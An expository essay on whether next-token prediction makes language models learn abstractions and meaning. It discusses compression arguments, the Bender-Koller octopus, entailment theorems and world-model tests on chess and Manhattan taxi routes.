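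A model with only these counts has to give "on" and "off" a probability of 1/2 each, for a loss of one bit. A model that starts with "off" and changes the state at every "flip" predicts the last word with certainty, for a loss of zero. Next-token training therefore favours the second model, even though the co-occurrence counts used in the theory of word vectors give no information about the last word in these texts.

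## The case that good prediction requires abstraction

A table listing all four lamp texts would predict the last word as well as a model that follows the lamp. With 40 steps instead of two, the table would need about a trillion rows, while the rule "start at off and change at every flip" would stay the same length. Many people who expect language models to form abstractions think that ordinary text is like this, with the whole world in place of the lamp. Their argument has four premises:

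1. Processes in the world produce text. They include physical events, the rules of games, and the knowledge and aims of writers.
2. Once a model has learned the surface patterns of language, it can reduce its remaining loss only by modelling those processes.
3. Training finds what reduces the loss.
4. A model has too little capacity to store every case separately, so it has to learn general rules.

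If all four are true, a model trained far enough will contain internal abstractions of the things its training text is about. This argument is informal, unlike the theorems about what an ideal predictor must track.

### The detective novel

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever illustrated this argument with a mystery novel in a 2022 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* On the novel's last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. An attentive reader can narrow it down to two or three suspects. Sutskever argued that a model that guesses this word well must have understood something significant about the novel. He added that understanding is hard to define, but anyone can measure how well a model guesses the next word and work on improving its guesses.

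Suppose the next word in a mystery novel is the culprit's name, and there are five suspects. A model that gives each suspect a probability of 1/5 has a loss of 2.32 bits on that word. A model that uses the clues to give the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, this reduction of 2.17 bits lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002 bits per token.

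A model could also guess the culprit without following the clues. It could pick a character the reader has stopped suspecting, as mystery writers often do, or recall a plot summary if its training data contained one. A fairer test would use two versions of an unpublished novel, with one clue altered so that the culprit changes.

In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said more generally that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that prediction is statistics, but said that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them. For text written by people, this includes the writers' thoughts, feelings and ideas.

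Many tokens can be predicted without much abstraction. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, uses the phrase "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student" as an example. Predicting "Hunter" takes knowledge of the world, while the comma depends on punctuation and "a" on grammar. Wei notes that "student" may be impossible to predict. The prediction loss averages over all these tokens.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A writer can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. A perfect predictor might therefore need abilities that human writers lack. But nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes with several hundred digits each, so a model will predict the factors badly in lines like that. That an ability would lower the loss is only weak evidence that a model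 will acquire it.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever uses "compressing" in a precise sense when he talks about compressing statistics. A program can use a language model to compress a text so that a token with probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is also the token's contribution to the prediction loss.

The usual method is arithmetic coding. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width $w$ of the final interval is the probability the model gives to the whole text.

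Any number inside this interval identifies the text, and writing one down in binary takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits. For "Paris is in France", the better of the two models discussed earlier gives an interval of width 1/65,536, so the sentence takes about 16 bits. With the worse model, it takes about 27. Whoever decompresses the file runs the same model and recomputes the same intervals.

Claude Shannon linked probabilities to code lengths in 1948. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this link to test language models as compressors. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also reduced patches of photographs to less than half their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text and its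 weights stayed fixed during the test, so it must have adapted to the images through its context.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed gigabyte and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original. The full cost of sending a text to someone who doesn't have the model is

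$$\text{total length}=\text{length of the model}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If both terms have to be small, a general rule that covers many cases is better than a long list of the cases. This is why people connect compression with abstraction.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises a talk in which Sutskever developed the idea. When a good compressor is given two files joined together, it will use patterns in one to shorten the other, so the result should be no longer than the two files compressed separately. Any saving comes from structure that the files share. An English and a Portuguese encyclopedia, for example, describe the same cities and wars.

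In theory, the best way to compress data is to replace it with the shortest program that outputs it. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever claims that large neural networks approximate this ideal, because a network is a kind of small computer and training searches through the programs it could run. According to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he conceded that the theory doesn't explain why simple linear probes can extract so much information from a network.

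The comparison with an ideal compressor suggests that good prediction requires abstraction, but doesn't prove it. Standard training measures only the second term of the total length. Developers choose the number of weights in advance, and the loss doesn't directly penalise a network for using them to store a long list of cases. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, while a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The shortest program that produces a detective novel might require more computation than the network can do before it has to predict the culprit's name.

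### What a model learns first

If the argument is right, models should learn surface patterns first and turn to deeper structure only when those run out. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes this sequence for a model that predicts text one character at a time:

| What the model has learned | Approximate loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| nothing, all bytes equally likely | 8 |
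| how common letters and spaces are | 5 |
| words, spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| which words occur near each other | just under 3 |
| enough word order for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| consistent pronouns and imitation of genres | 1–2 |
| what human readers know | 0.7 |

The figures are rough illustrations and don't come from a single training run, but they show how little of the loss depends on the things people care about. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has to guess between "he" and "she" loses one bit, which adds only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters.

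On this view, once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining errors are mistakes about the world, such as whether a character is dead or whether ice cream in a freezer melts. Gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it reached a loss below 0.7 and predicted every text as well as a person.

The number alone can't support so strong a conclusion. Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia is about 0.66 bits per character, which is already below 0.7, but that file is full of repetitive markup, and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. A low average on one collection of text doesn't show which predictions a model gets right.

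*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistical properties of text to explain why loss falls as training data grows and to predict how quickly. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and the second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Neither is defined in terms of the world, but if following a plot makes later words more predictable, the second property already includes that effect. The result therefore leaves open whether models represent the world, but it means that a smoothly falling loss is only weak evidence that they do.

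Gwern writes that the argument did not convince him until he saw the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Before then, he thought that learning to reason might require more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning anything deeper. *larger language models may disappoint you* raises a related worry, that most of the important abilities might depend on a final, small reduction in loss that models cannot reach in practice.

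### Chess in four steps

Chess makes the argument easier to check, because the rules are exact and the board is a latent variable. A model might train on nothing but game records such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", where "Nf3" means a knight moves to the square f3.

**Notation.** The model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning that move numbers increase by one, that pieces have certain letters, and that squares run from a1 to h8. It could learn nearly all of this by counting which characters follow which. But correct notation sometimes depends on the board. If two white knights can reach d2, for example, the move must be written "Nbd2" or "Nfd2" to show which knight moved.

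**Common openings.** Here the useful knowledge is which moves players usually make at the start of a game, and a table of counts works well. The number of possible sequences is small at first, where a half-move is one player's turn:

| Half-moves played | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,902 |
| 4 | 197,281 |

Chess has about 69 trillion possible sequences of ten half-moves. Players concentrate on a small share of these, so a table of sequences can follow popular openings much further than it could follow every possible game, but most games eventually go beyond any table that could be stored. The table also has to store what follows "1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6" and "1. c4 e6 2. d4 Nf6" separately, even though they lead to the same position. A model that represents the board can learn what follows that position once.

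**Legal moves in new positions.** Once a game has left the table, the model does better if it knows where the pieces are and how they move. Suppose it gives a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to illegal moves. If it moved all of that probability to the legal moves, keeping their proportions the same, it would save

$$-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits per move. If $\varepsilon$ is 25%, the saving is 0.42 bits.

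Counting whole sequences no longer helps, but cruder rules can. For example, a piece is probably still on the square where the record last put it. This rule fails if an opponent has since captured the piece. It also doesn't show when a bishop can't leave a line because it is shielding its king from a rook. As such rules improve, replacing them with a representation of the board reduces the loss by less. If a collection of them gets $\varepsilon$ down to 1%, a perfect representation would save only another 0.014 bits per move.

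Weak players make different moves from strong ones, so estimating a player's strength helps a model predict the next move. Suppose half of all players are weak, and that weak players give away a piece on 20% of their moves and strong players on 2%. A single mistake of this kind raises the probability that a player is weak from 50% to 91%, and the model should then expect more mistakes from that player.

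Counting could help a model estimate the players' skill if the record lists their ratings or if beginners prefer certain openings. Without these cues, the model has to infer skill from the quality of the moves, which depends on the position. A good estimate in an unfamiliar middlegame therefore requires something like a representation of the board, as well as knowledge of how people play.

The goal is still to predict the players' moves, which may not be the best ones. On the podcast, Sutskever doubted that a much larger GPT model would beat the world chess champion unless someone had put a lot of very high-quality chess data online.

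So correct notation and popular openings are only weak evidence that a model has learned abstractions. Legal play in positions far from the training games is much stronger evidence, especially where the crude rules fail. But this evidence is still behavioural, so researchers who train models on chess moves also have to look for a representation of the board inside them.

### Does training find the abstraction?

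Processes in the world produce text, but a text preserves only some of what happened. To predict the text, a model doesn't need to represent everything that happened.

The claim that *only* modelling these processes can reduce the remaining loss is too strong for models that predict imperfectly. In the chess example, crude rules brought the loss close to its minimum. The claim becomes more plausible as a model approaches perfect prediction on varied text, but no real model predicts it perfectly.

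Whether capacity is too small depends on the model. According to Sutskever, GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. At two bytes per weight, it could in theory store about nine bits per token, which is more than a good model needs to encode ordinary text. Later models have much less storage per token. OLMo3-32B, an open model, has 32 billion weights and trained on 4.9 trillion tokens, which leaves only about 0.1 bits per token, so it can't store all of its training text.

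Good prediction also has to extend to cases that weren't in the training data. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add, but 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers. Gwern points out that a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so memorising needs less capacity until there are enough examples. A network with limited capacity can't store every sum, but it could still use a patchwork of narrow rules instead of a general method.

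The weakest premise is that training finds what reduces the loss. Training might never reach a general rule that would give a lower loss than the model's current shortcuts, because each small step starts from what the model has already learned. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) similarly argues that the objective itself offers no way to cheat, because good prediction requires preserving all the useful information in the data, but that the model is free to memorise and use surface correlations.

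Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that dismissing a language model as "just a next-token predictor" confuses the model's training objective with what training produces. Evolution shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, but a person doing algebra isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and nobody concludes from this that people don't really think.

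His example from a language model is a mechanism that nobody could have guessed from the training objective. Anthropic studied how Claude places line breaks and found that it represents its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, then compares that position with the line's length by what amounts to a rotation.

Alexander is right that training on prediction doesn't restrict a model to word statistics, but by the same reasoning it doesn't guarantee that the model contains abstractions. His comparison includes a monk who takes a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. A system shaped by an objective can behave quite differently in conditions unlike those that shaped it.

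Several solutions may achieve the lowest possible loss on the training data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a case in which different weights all minimise the loss on the training distribution, but only some of them also work on unfamiliar inputs. Training on more diverse contexts led to the solutions that generalise. Diversity may eliminate the other solutions or make the general ones easier to find. Either way, the solution a model learns depends on the data as well as the objective.

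In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps using general solutions after it learns them. They used versions of OLMo3 saved at different points in pretraining. In one test, they gave the model arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

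OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its loss and standard benchmark results looked stable. Other tests showed similar swings. For instance, after about a hundred facts about a historical figure, the model could name him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about his life moved between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

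Random noise in training doesn't seem to explain this. One further training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow computations compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which ones the model uses. The 32-billion-weight model generalised more often than the seven-billion-weight one, but it showed the same instability on harder tasks.

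Despite the fall to 0%, the model probably still had the general method for subtraction, but the shortcut determined its answer. It remained good at ordinary maths problems throughout, and 4 is a reasonable prediction after the answers 1, 2 and 3. If this explanation is right, a model can acquire an abstraction and still not use it reliably, even when its prediction loss gives no sign of a problem.

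## The case that text alone cannot give meaning

Some linguists and philosophers would deny that a model had learned what any word means, even if it formed every abstraction its training text can support and used them all reliably. The best-known argument for this view comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which researchers in language processing split about evenly over whether training only on text could ever give a model more than a trivial understanding of language.

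### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a person uses language to do, such as getting someone to open a window. It always concerns something outside language, though this can be as abstract as a bank account. They then define meaning as a relation between the two:

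$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents. The pair $(e,i)$ belongs to $M$ if people can use expression $e$ to evoke intent $i$. Understanding $e$ means working out $i$ from it.

Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same across all their uses. Listeners combine it with what they know about the situation. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon", "Napoleon" conventionally refers to the emperor, and the listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. Conventional meanings also connect language to things outside it, because we must be able to test them for truth against a model of the world.

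Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects forms to something outside language, so training data that contains only forms doesn't provide enough signal to learn the connection. They illustrate this with a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They agree that the test is unfair, and say that this is their point. Children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn words best when an adult names something they are both paying attention to.

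The claim about insufficient signal is the most open to dispute. If people's intents affect which words they write, their text contains evidence about those intents. How much a learner can recover from that evidence is an open question.

### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

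O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say this in response to similar messages. A may find the reply meaningful, but according to Bender and Koller, A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what A means and cannot keep up the deception.

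The story supports two claims. One is that O doesn't know what "coconut" refers to and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. The other is a prediction that O's replies will sooner or later differ from those of someone who understands English.

Bender and Koller defend the prediction by arguing that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O would only have to do that if it stored its replies case by case. A general rule can cover new cases, as the rule for the lamp covers sequences of any length. They also tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat assistants give sensible answers to such questions, although their developers have trained them on more than raw text. The prediction now looks weak, but the claim about picking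 out a coconut doesn't depend on how good the replies are.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object in *The Singleton Fallacy* that the octopus story confuses a lack of experience with a limitation of text. They argue that a person who had never fought a bear would probably give no better advice, and that the octopus could have replied that it had no idea. They are right about the advice, but a person who has never fought a bear can still point to the sticks, and the octopus cannot.

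Sahlgren and Carlsson's title refers to the mistake of treating "understanding" as a single thing. They distinguish the structural understanding needed to produce coherent language from the referential understanding needed to identify things in the world and the social understanding needed to interpret people's intentions. Bender and Koller's definition mainly covers the social kind. Sahlgren and Carlsson describe language models' understanding as entirely structural, so the two sides disagree about the facts less than they seem to. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, but they don't count any relation between forms and deeper linguistic structure as meaning, because people use language to convey intents.

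### Perception, action and goals

Psychologists have a related objection. Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, ask whether language models could serve as a theory of how people represent word meanings. They favour an account in which a word points to a concept, and perception and action connect the concept to the world. When someone shouts "Watch out for the car!", you can spot the car because your concept of a car includes what cars look like, and you can jump back onto the pavement because it includes where they drive.

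Lake and Murphy find that models match people's judgements of word similarity fairly well. But they think the models depend too much on patterns in text and are too weakly connected to the goals, desires and beliefs that people use words to express. For example, someone at dinner who says "That knife is dirty" has recognised a knife and the crust of food on it. A listener who fetches a clean one has also worked out an unstated request.

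Another of their examples is easier for a model trained on text. Marjorie can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her colleague Todd can infer that Fred needs feeding and letting out. People write a lot about what dogs need, so a model could learn this inference from text, but it would need some kind of visual input to notice the dirty knife. Text can therefore supply part of a human concept. Lake and Murphy also judge models by their similarity to people, and a model could fall short of that standard while still having an internal abstraction for "dog" that guides its predictions.

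### Reflecting meaning or using it

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes a necessary condition for understanding, which she calls the Functioning Criterion. If a system understands meaning, the meanings of its internal states must help causally explain its behavior. She leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness or a body.

She thinks language models probably fail this condition. People place words according to what they mean, so a large body of text contains a lot of information about meaning. On her view, a model's output reflects this information without the model representing meanings. For example, "policeman" and "man" get similar word vectors because both fit into "The … found the suspect". The vectors are similar because the words appear in similar positions in text, which only indirectly reflects a similarity in meaning.

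The explanation works well for word vectors, whose geometry researchers can derive from pair counts. Titus extends it to larger models because their training also optimises prediction from the statistics of text, but a training objective doesn't determine what mechanism a model will learn. A model might correctly follow the lamp through 40 steps it has never seen in that order. Titus could say that this model also tracks statistics, because she counts the probability of the next word as a statistical property. But that wouldn't explain how the model gets the probability right in a new case. An explanation would have to include an internal state that changes whenever the lamp does.

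Titus accepts that evidence of this kind could count. She discusses a test proposed by the linguist Christopher Potts, similar to the intervention test, of whether a network's internal causes and effects match those of a semantic account. She finds the approach promising but doesn't think the study she examines, of Google's BERT model, provides strong evidence. Experiments could therefore answer her objection, unlike an objection that rests on how we define meaning.

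### Meaning as a web of relations

Another reply to Bender and Koller is that meaning may not need reference. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. In the paper's example, a postage stamp would still be a stamp if it were made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, because of its role in sending things. A model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered has acquired part of that role. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that many human concepts, such as justice, prime numbers and quarks, aren't directly grounded in perception either.

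Logical words are the easiest case for this theory. The role of "and" consists of simple rules: from A and B separately we can infer "A and B", and from "A and B" we can infer A. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" has no meaning when a language model outputs it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) finds conceptual theories more suitable for language models than theories of direct reference, but argues that even if meaning is based on inference, it needs some contact with the world. Speakers must be able to say "this is a cat" because of what they see, and to act because of what they hear.

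Another objection is that a pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things. A family tree with the names removed, for example, fits many families. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, traces this objection to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928 and replies that distances between vectors in a language model constrain the possible matches much more than a bare pattern of relations would.

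As evidence, Søgaard points out that programs can produce bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word vectors of two languages, without any examples of translations. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. That seems too strong, since the relations between words could match across two languages simply because speakers of both describe the same world. The alignments he cites between language models and image models are better evidence, because images depend on what things look like. But researchers compute the mapping from outside, so it shows that a model's structure would be easy to connect to the world, not that the model has made the connection.

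Bender and Koller conceded in 2020 that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if systems trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as systems trained on example translations. But they added that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted as not requiring understanding, performance can't refute their claim about meaning.

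### Reference through a history of use

Words may get their reference from a community's use of them rather than from the individual speaker. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because their community has a history of using those names. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words of a model trained on the community's writing may refer in much the same way.

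Søgaard thinks this theory is too permissive. Suppose two models are trained on the sentence "Benny slams the door" and learn to predict "door", one from "slams" and the other from "Benny". Their words have the same history, so the theory gives no reason to say that the first model understands better. A model that had learned only that full stops often precede capital letters would also meet the theory's standard. A defender of the theory could reply that reference is easy but understanding requires more.

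Others think reference requires a particular kind of contact with people. By Søgaard's account, Mollo and Millière hold that a model can acquire reference by learning from human feedback, which would limit reference to chatbots. If this is right, next-token prediction alone never produces reference. Søgaard objects that feedback training might leave a model's weights unchanged because the model was already good at dialogue. The model would then be identical before and after feedback training, yet only the trained version and its copies would refer to anything, which he calls absurd. But people who think that history determines reference should expect such cases, just as a perfectly forged banknote isn't money even though it is physically identical to a real one.

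Søgaard's own view combines internal structure with history. He suggests that structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and history for proper names.

### What a learner can get from assertions

Code on GitHub often includes tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 after a line that sets it to 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to be true, so the text contains clues about what the code does. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could use these clues if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examine mathematically whether such clues would be enough for an ideal learner to acquire meaning.

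Their learner can run any finite number of tests of whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. From the results, it must build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't run these tests, then uses the representations to decide whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

This is possible if each expression keeps the same value wherever it is valid, as in a language of simple sums. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string that has the same value. It then represents both "2+6" and "5+3" by "8", so the second program only has to check whether the representations match.

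It can become impossible when values depend on context. Consider a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number $M$, which may be infinite. The learner has to represent the expressions "$n<M$" and "True" so that the second program can tell, for any $n$, whether they have the same value. Suppose $M$ is infinite, so the values always match, and the learner stops after a finite number of questions, the largest of which used $n=1000$. A language with $M=1001$ would have given the same answers, so the learner builds the same representations for both languages. But at $n=1001$ the expression "$n<M$" is true in the first language and false in the second, so the second program must be wrong about one of them.

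The proof requires perfect performance over an unlimited range. If $n$ had a maximum, the learner could find $M$ quickly by repeatedly halving the range. With no maximum, a person who could run the programs only a finite number of times before the test would face the same problem as the learner, unless someone told them $M$. The theorem therefore seems to describe a limit of finite evidence more than a handicap specific to text. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

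### Recovering entailment from probabilities

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a more positive result. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. They begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. If $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by $y$, then

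$$x\text{ entails }y\iff p(xy)=p(xx)$$

Suppose that John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats. A speaker who knows the number can say "John has a cat" or "John has at least two cats" if it is true, or end the text. With two or three cats, each option has probability 1/3; with one cat, the speaker has only two options, each with probability 1/2. Averaging over the four situations gives:

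| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least two cats | a cat | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| at least two cats | at least two cats | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| a cat | at least two cats | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| a cat | a cat | 17/144 ≈ 0.118 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so having at least two cats entails having a cat. The last two differ, so the reverse doesn't hold. We can infer the entailment from the probabilities alone, without any information about John.

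People don't choose true sentences at random, and they rarely say the same thing twice. The main theorem therefore uses speakers who balance the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. For these speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. The right side makes the same comparison after $y$ itself, when repeating $y$ adds no information. If the two sides are equal, $y$ adds no information after $x$ either.

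The theorem assumes perfect probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that getting good enough probabilities by counting would take a corpus of about $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A language model can generalise beyond counts, but the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability of the same sentence appearing twice in a row. People so rarely write this that training hardly penalises a bad estimate. In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, a simple model of short word sequences distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance. Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of 2022 could do the same for natural language.

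Even so, the result weakens the claim that form contains too little signal. If suitable speakers produce the text, its form contains everything needed to determine which sentences entail which, but this doesn't show that a learner could identify a cat.

### The test on real models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left side. The theory predicts a score near zero for entailed pairs and higher scores for other pairs.

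On four general datasets, the score distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance and better than sentence length did, but in the wrong direction, with entailed pairs scoring higher. Models with lower prediction loss tended to do better on this reversed test. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model also improved as it trained, rising sharply on three of the datasets after about a billion tokens. For sentences that tested "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.

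To find out what had gone wrong, they looked for redundancy in ordinary writing. They used two automatic classifiers to test whether five consecutive sentences entailed the next one, then checked the results by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. By their conservative estimate, speakers who always avoid redundancy would write such a sentence at most about 0.005% of the time. Real writers restate things, for example when they explain them.

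The reversed sign counts against this theory of speakers, but the models' probabilities still carry information about entailment. It is less clear how much of that information comes from meaning. An entailed sentence often shares words and a topic with the sentence before it, which could be enough to make it more probable. Comparing the score with sentence length doesn't rule this out. Bender and Koller cite a study in which BERT relied on word overlap to judge entailment in one of these datasets.

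### What the dispute decides

A chess model could contain a working copy of the board even if its tokens refer to nothing. Conversely, if a history of use is enough for reference, the model that has learned only about full stops and capital letters can refer to things despite having almost no internal structure. So we could settle what reference requires without learning which abstractions a model contains.

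If text alone cannot give meaning, that would affect whether we should say that a model understands what it writes. Ellie Pavlick, whose view *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, thinks researchers should examine a model's representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Such work could answer Titus, whose criterion concerns how the model functions, but it couldn't persuade someone who thinks meaning requires communicative intent.

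## The case that models learn shortcuts instead of general rules

Experiments can test whether models learn shortcuts, even if we haven't settled what meaning is. If a set of narrow rules has almost the same loss on the training data as a general rule, training may stop at the narrow rules, which fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The narrow rules can be fairly sophisticated, like the rule fragments researchers have reported in models trained on Othello games. Proponents of the shortcut view claim that such rules don't form a consistent picture of the domain.

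### Legal moves without a board

A program can predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing the board, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). In their example, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, as in Connect Four, but they keep playing until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a program ignores the discs and always gives every column a probability of 1/7. All its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions.

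Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-token predictions match the rules in every state has recovered the rules completely. But a model that matches them in nearly every state may have recovered almost nothing, because two different states can allow the same next tokens for many steps before a token is legal in one and illegal in the other. A useful test therefore has to include longer continuations.

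By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two histories of a rule-governed sequence lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. The **compression test** checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The **distinction test** checks whether the model uses the right continuations to separate histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model gets right, and its precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. The program that ignores the discs accepts the same continuations after every history, so it passes the compression test but has zero recall on the distinction test.

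### Taxi routes in Manhattan

To try these tests on trained models, Vafa and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them through a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Then they trained transformers, the attention-based networks that most language models use, to predict the next token in these sequences. The models had up to 1.5 billion weights, and their training data included no map.

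The experimenters made three training sets. One contained shortest routes, another contained routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, as if traffic varied, and the third contained random walks. All the models looked excellent on the usual measures. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The new tests gave a different result:

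| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 everywhere. When two routes led to the same corner and had the same destination, the models trained on shortest routes usually accepted different continuations. A linear probe could still read the corner from their activations more than 90% of the time, so this is another case where information that can be read from a model's activations doesn't consistently guide its output.

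The compression test is strict. A pair of routes scores zero if the model wrongly distinguishes between them even once. A continuation counts as accepted only if the model gives every token a probability above 1%, so a drop from 1.1% to 0.9% can count as a failure. This strictness may explain part of the low compression score for random walks, but the models trained on shortest routes also did badly in a more practical test.

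In that test, the experimenters simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal turn, picked at random, that still left a route to the destination. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at every turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The model trained on random walks still succeeded 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours.

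Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the routes each model generated. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The map for the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They then took correct routes and introduced random errors at the same rate as this model. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors aren't just random. But this model also handled detours well, so a model with an incoherent reconstructed map can still have a good deal of practical knowledge of the streets.

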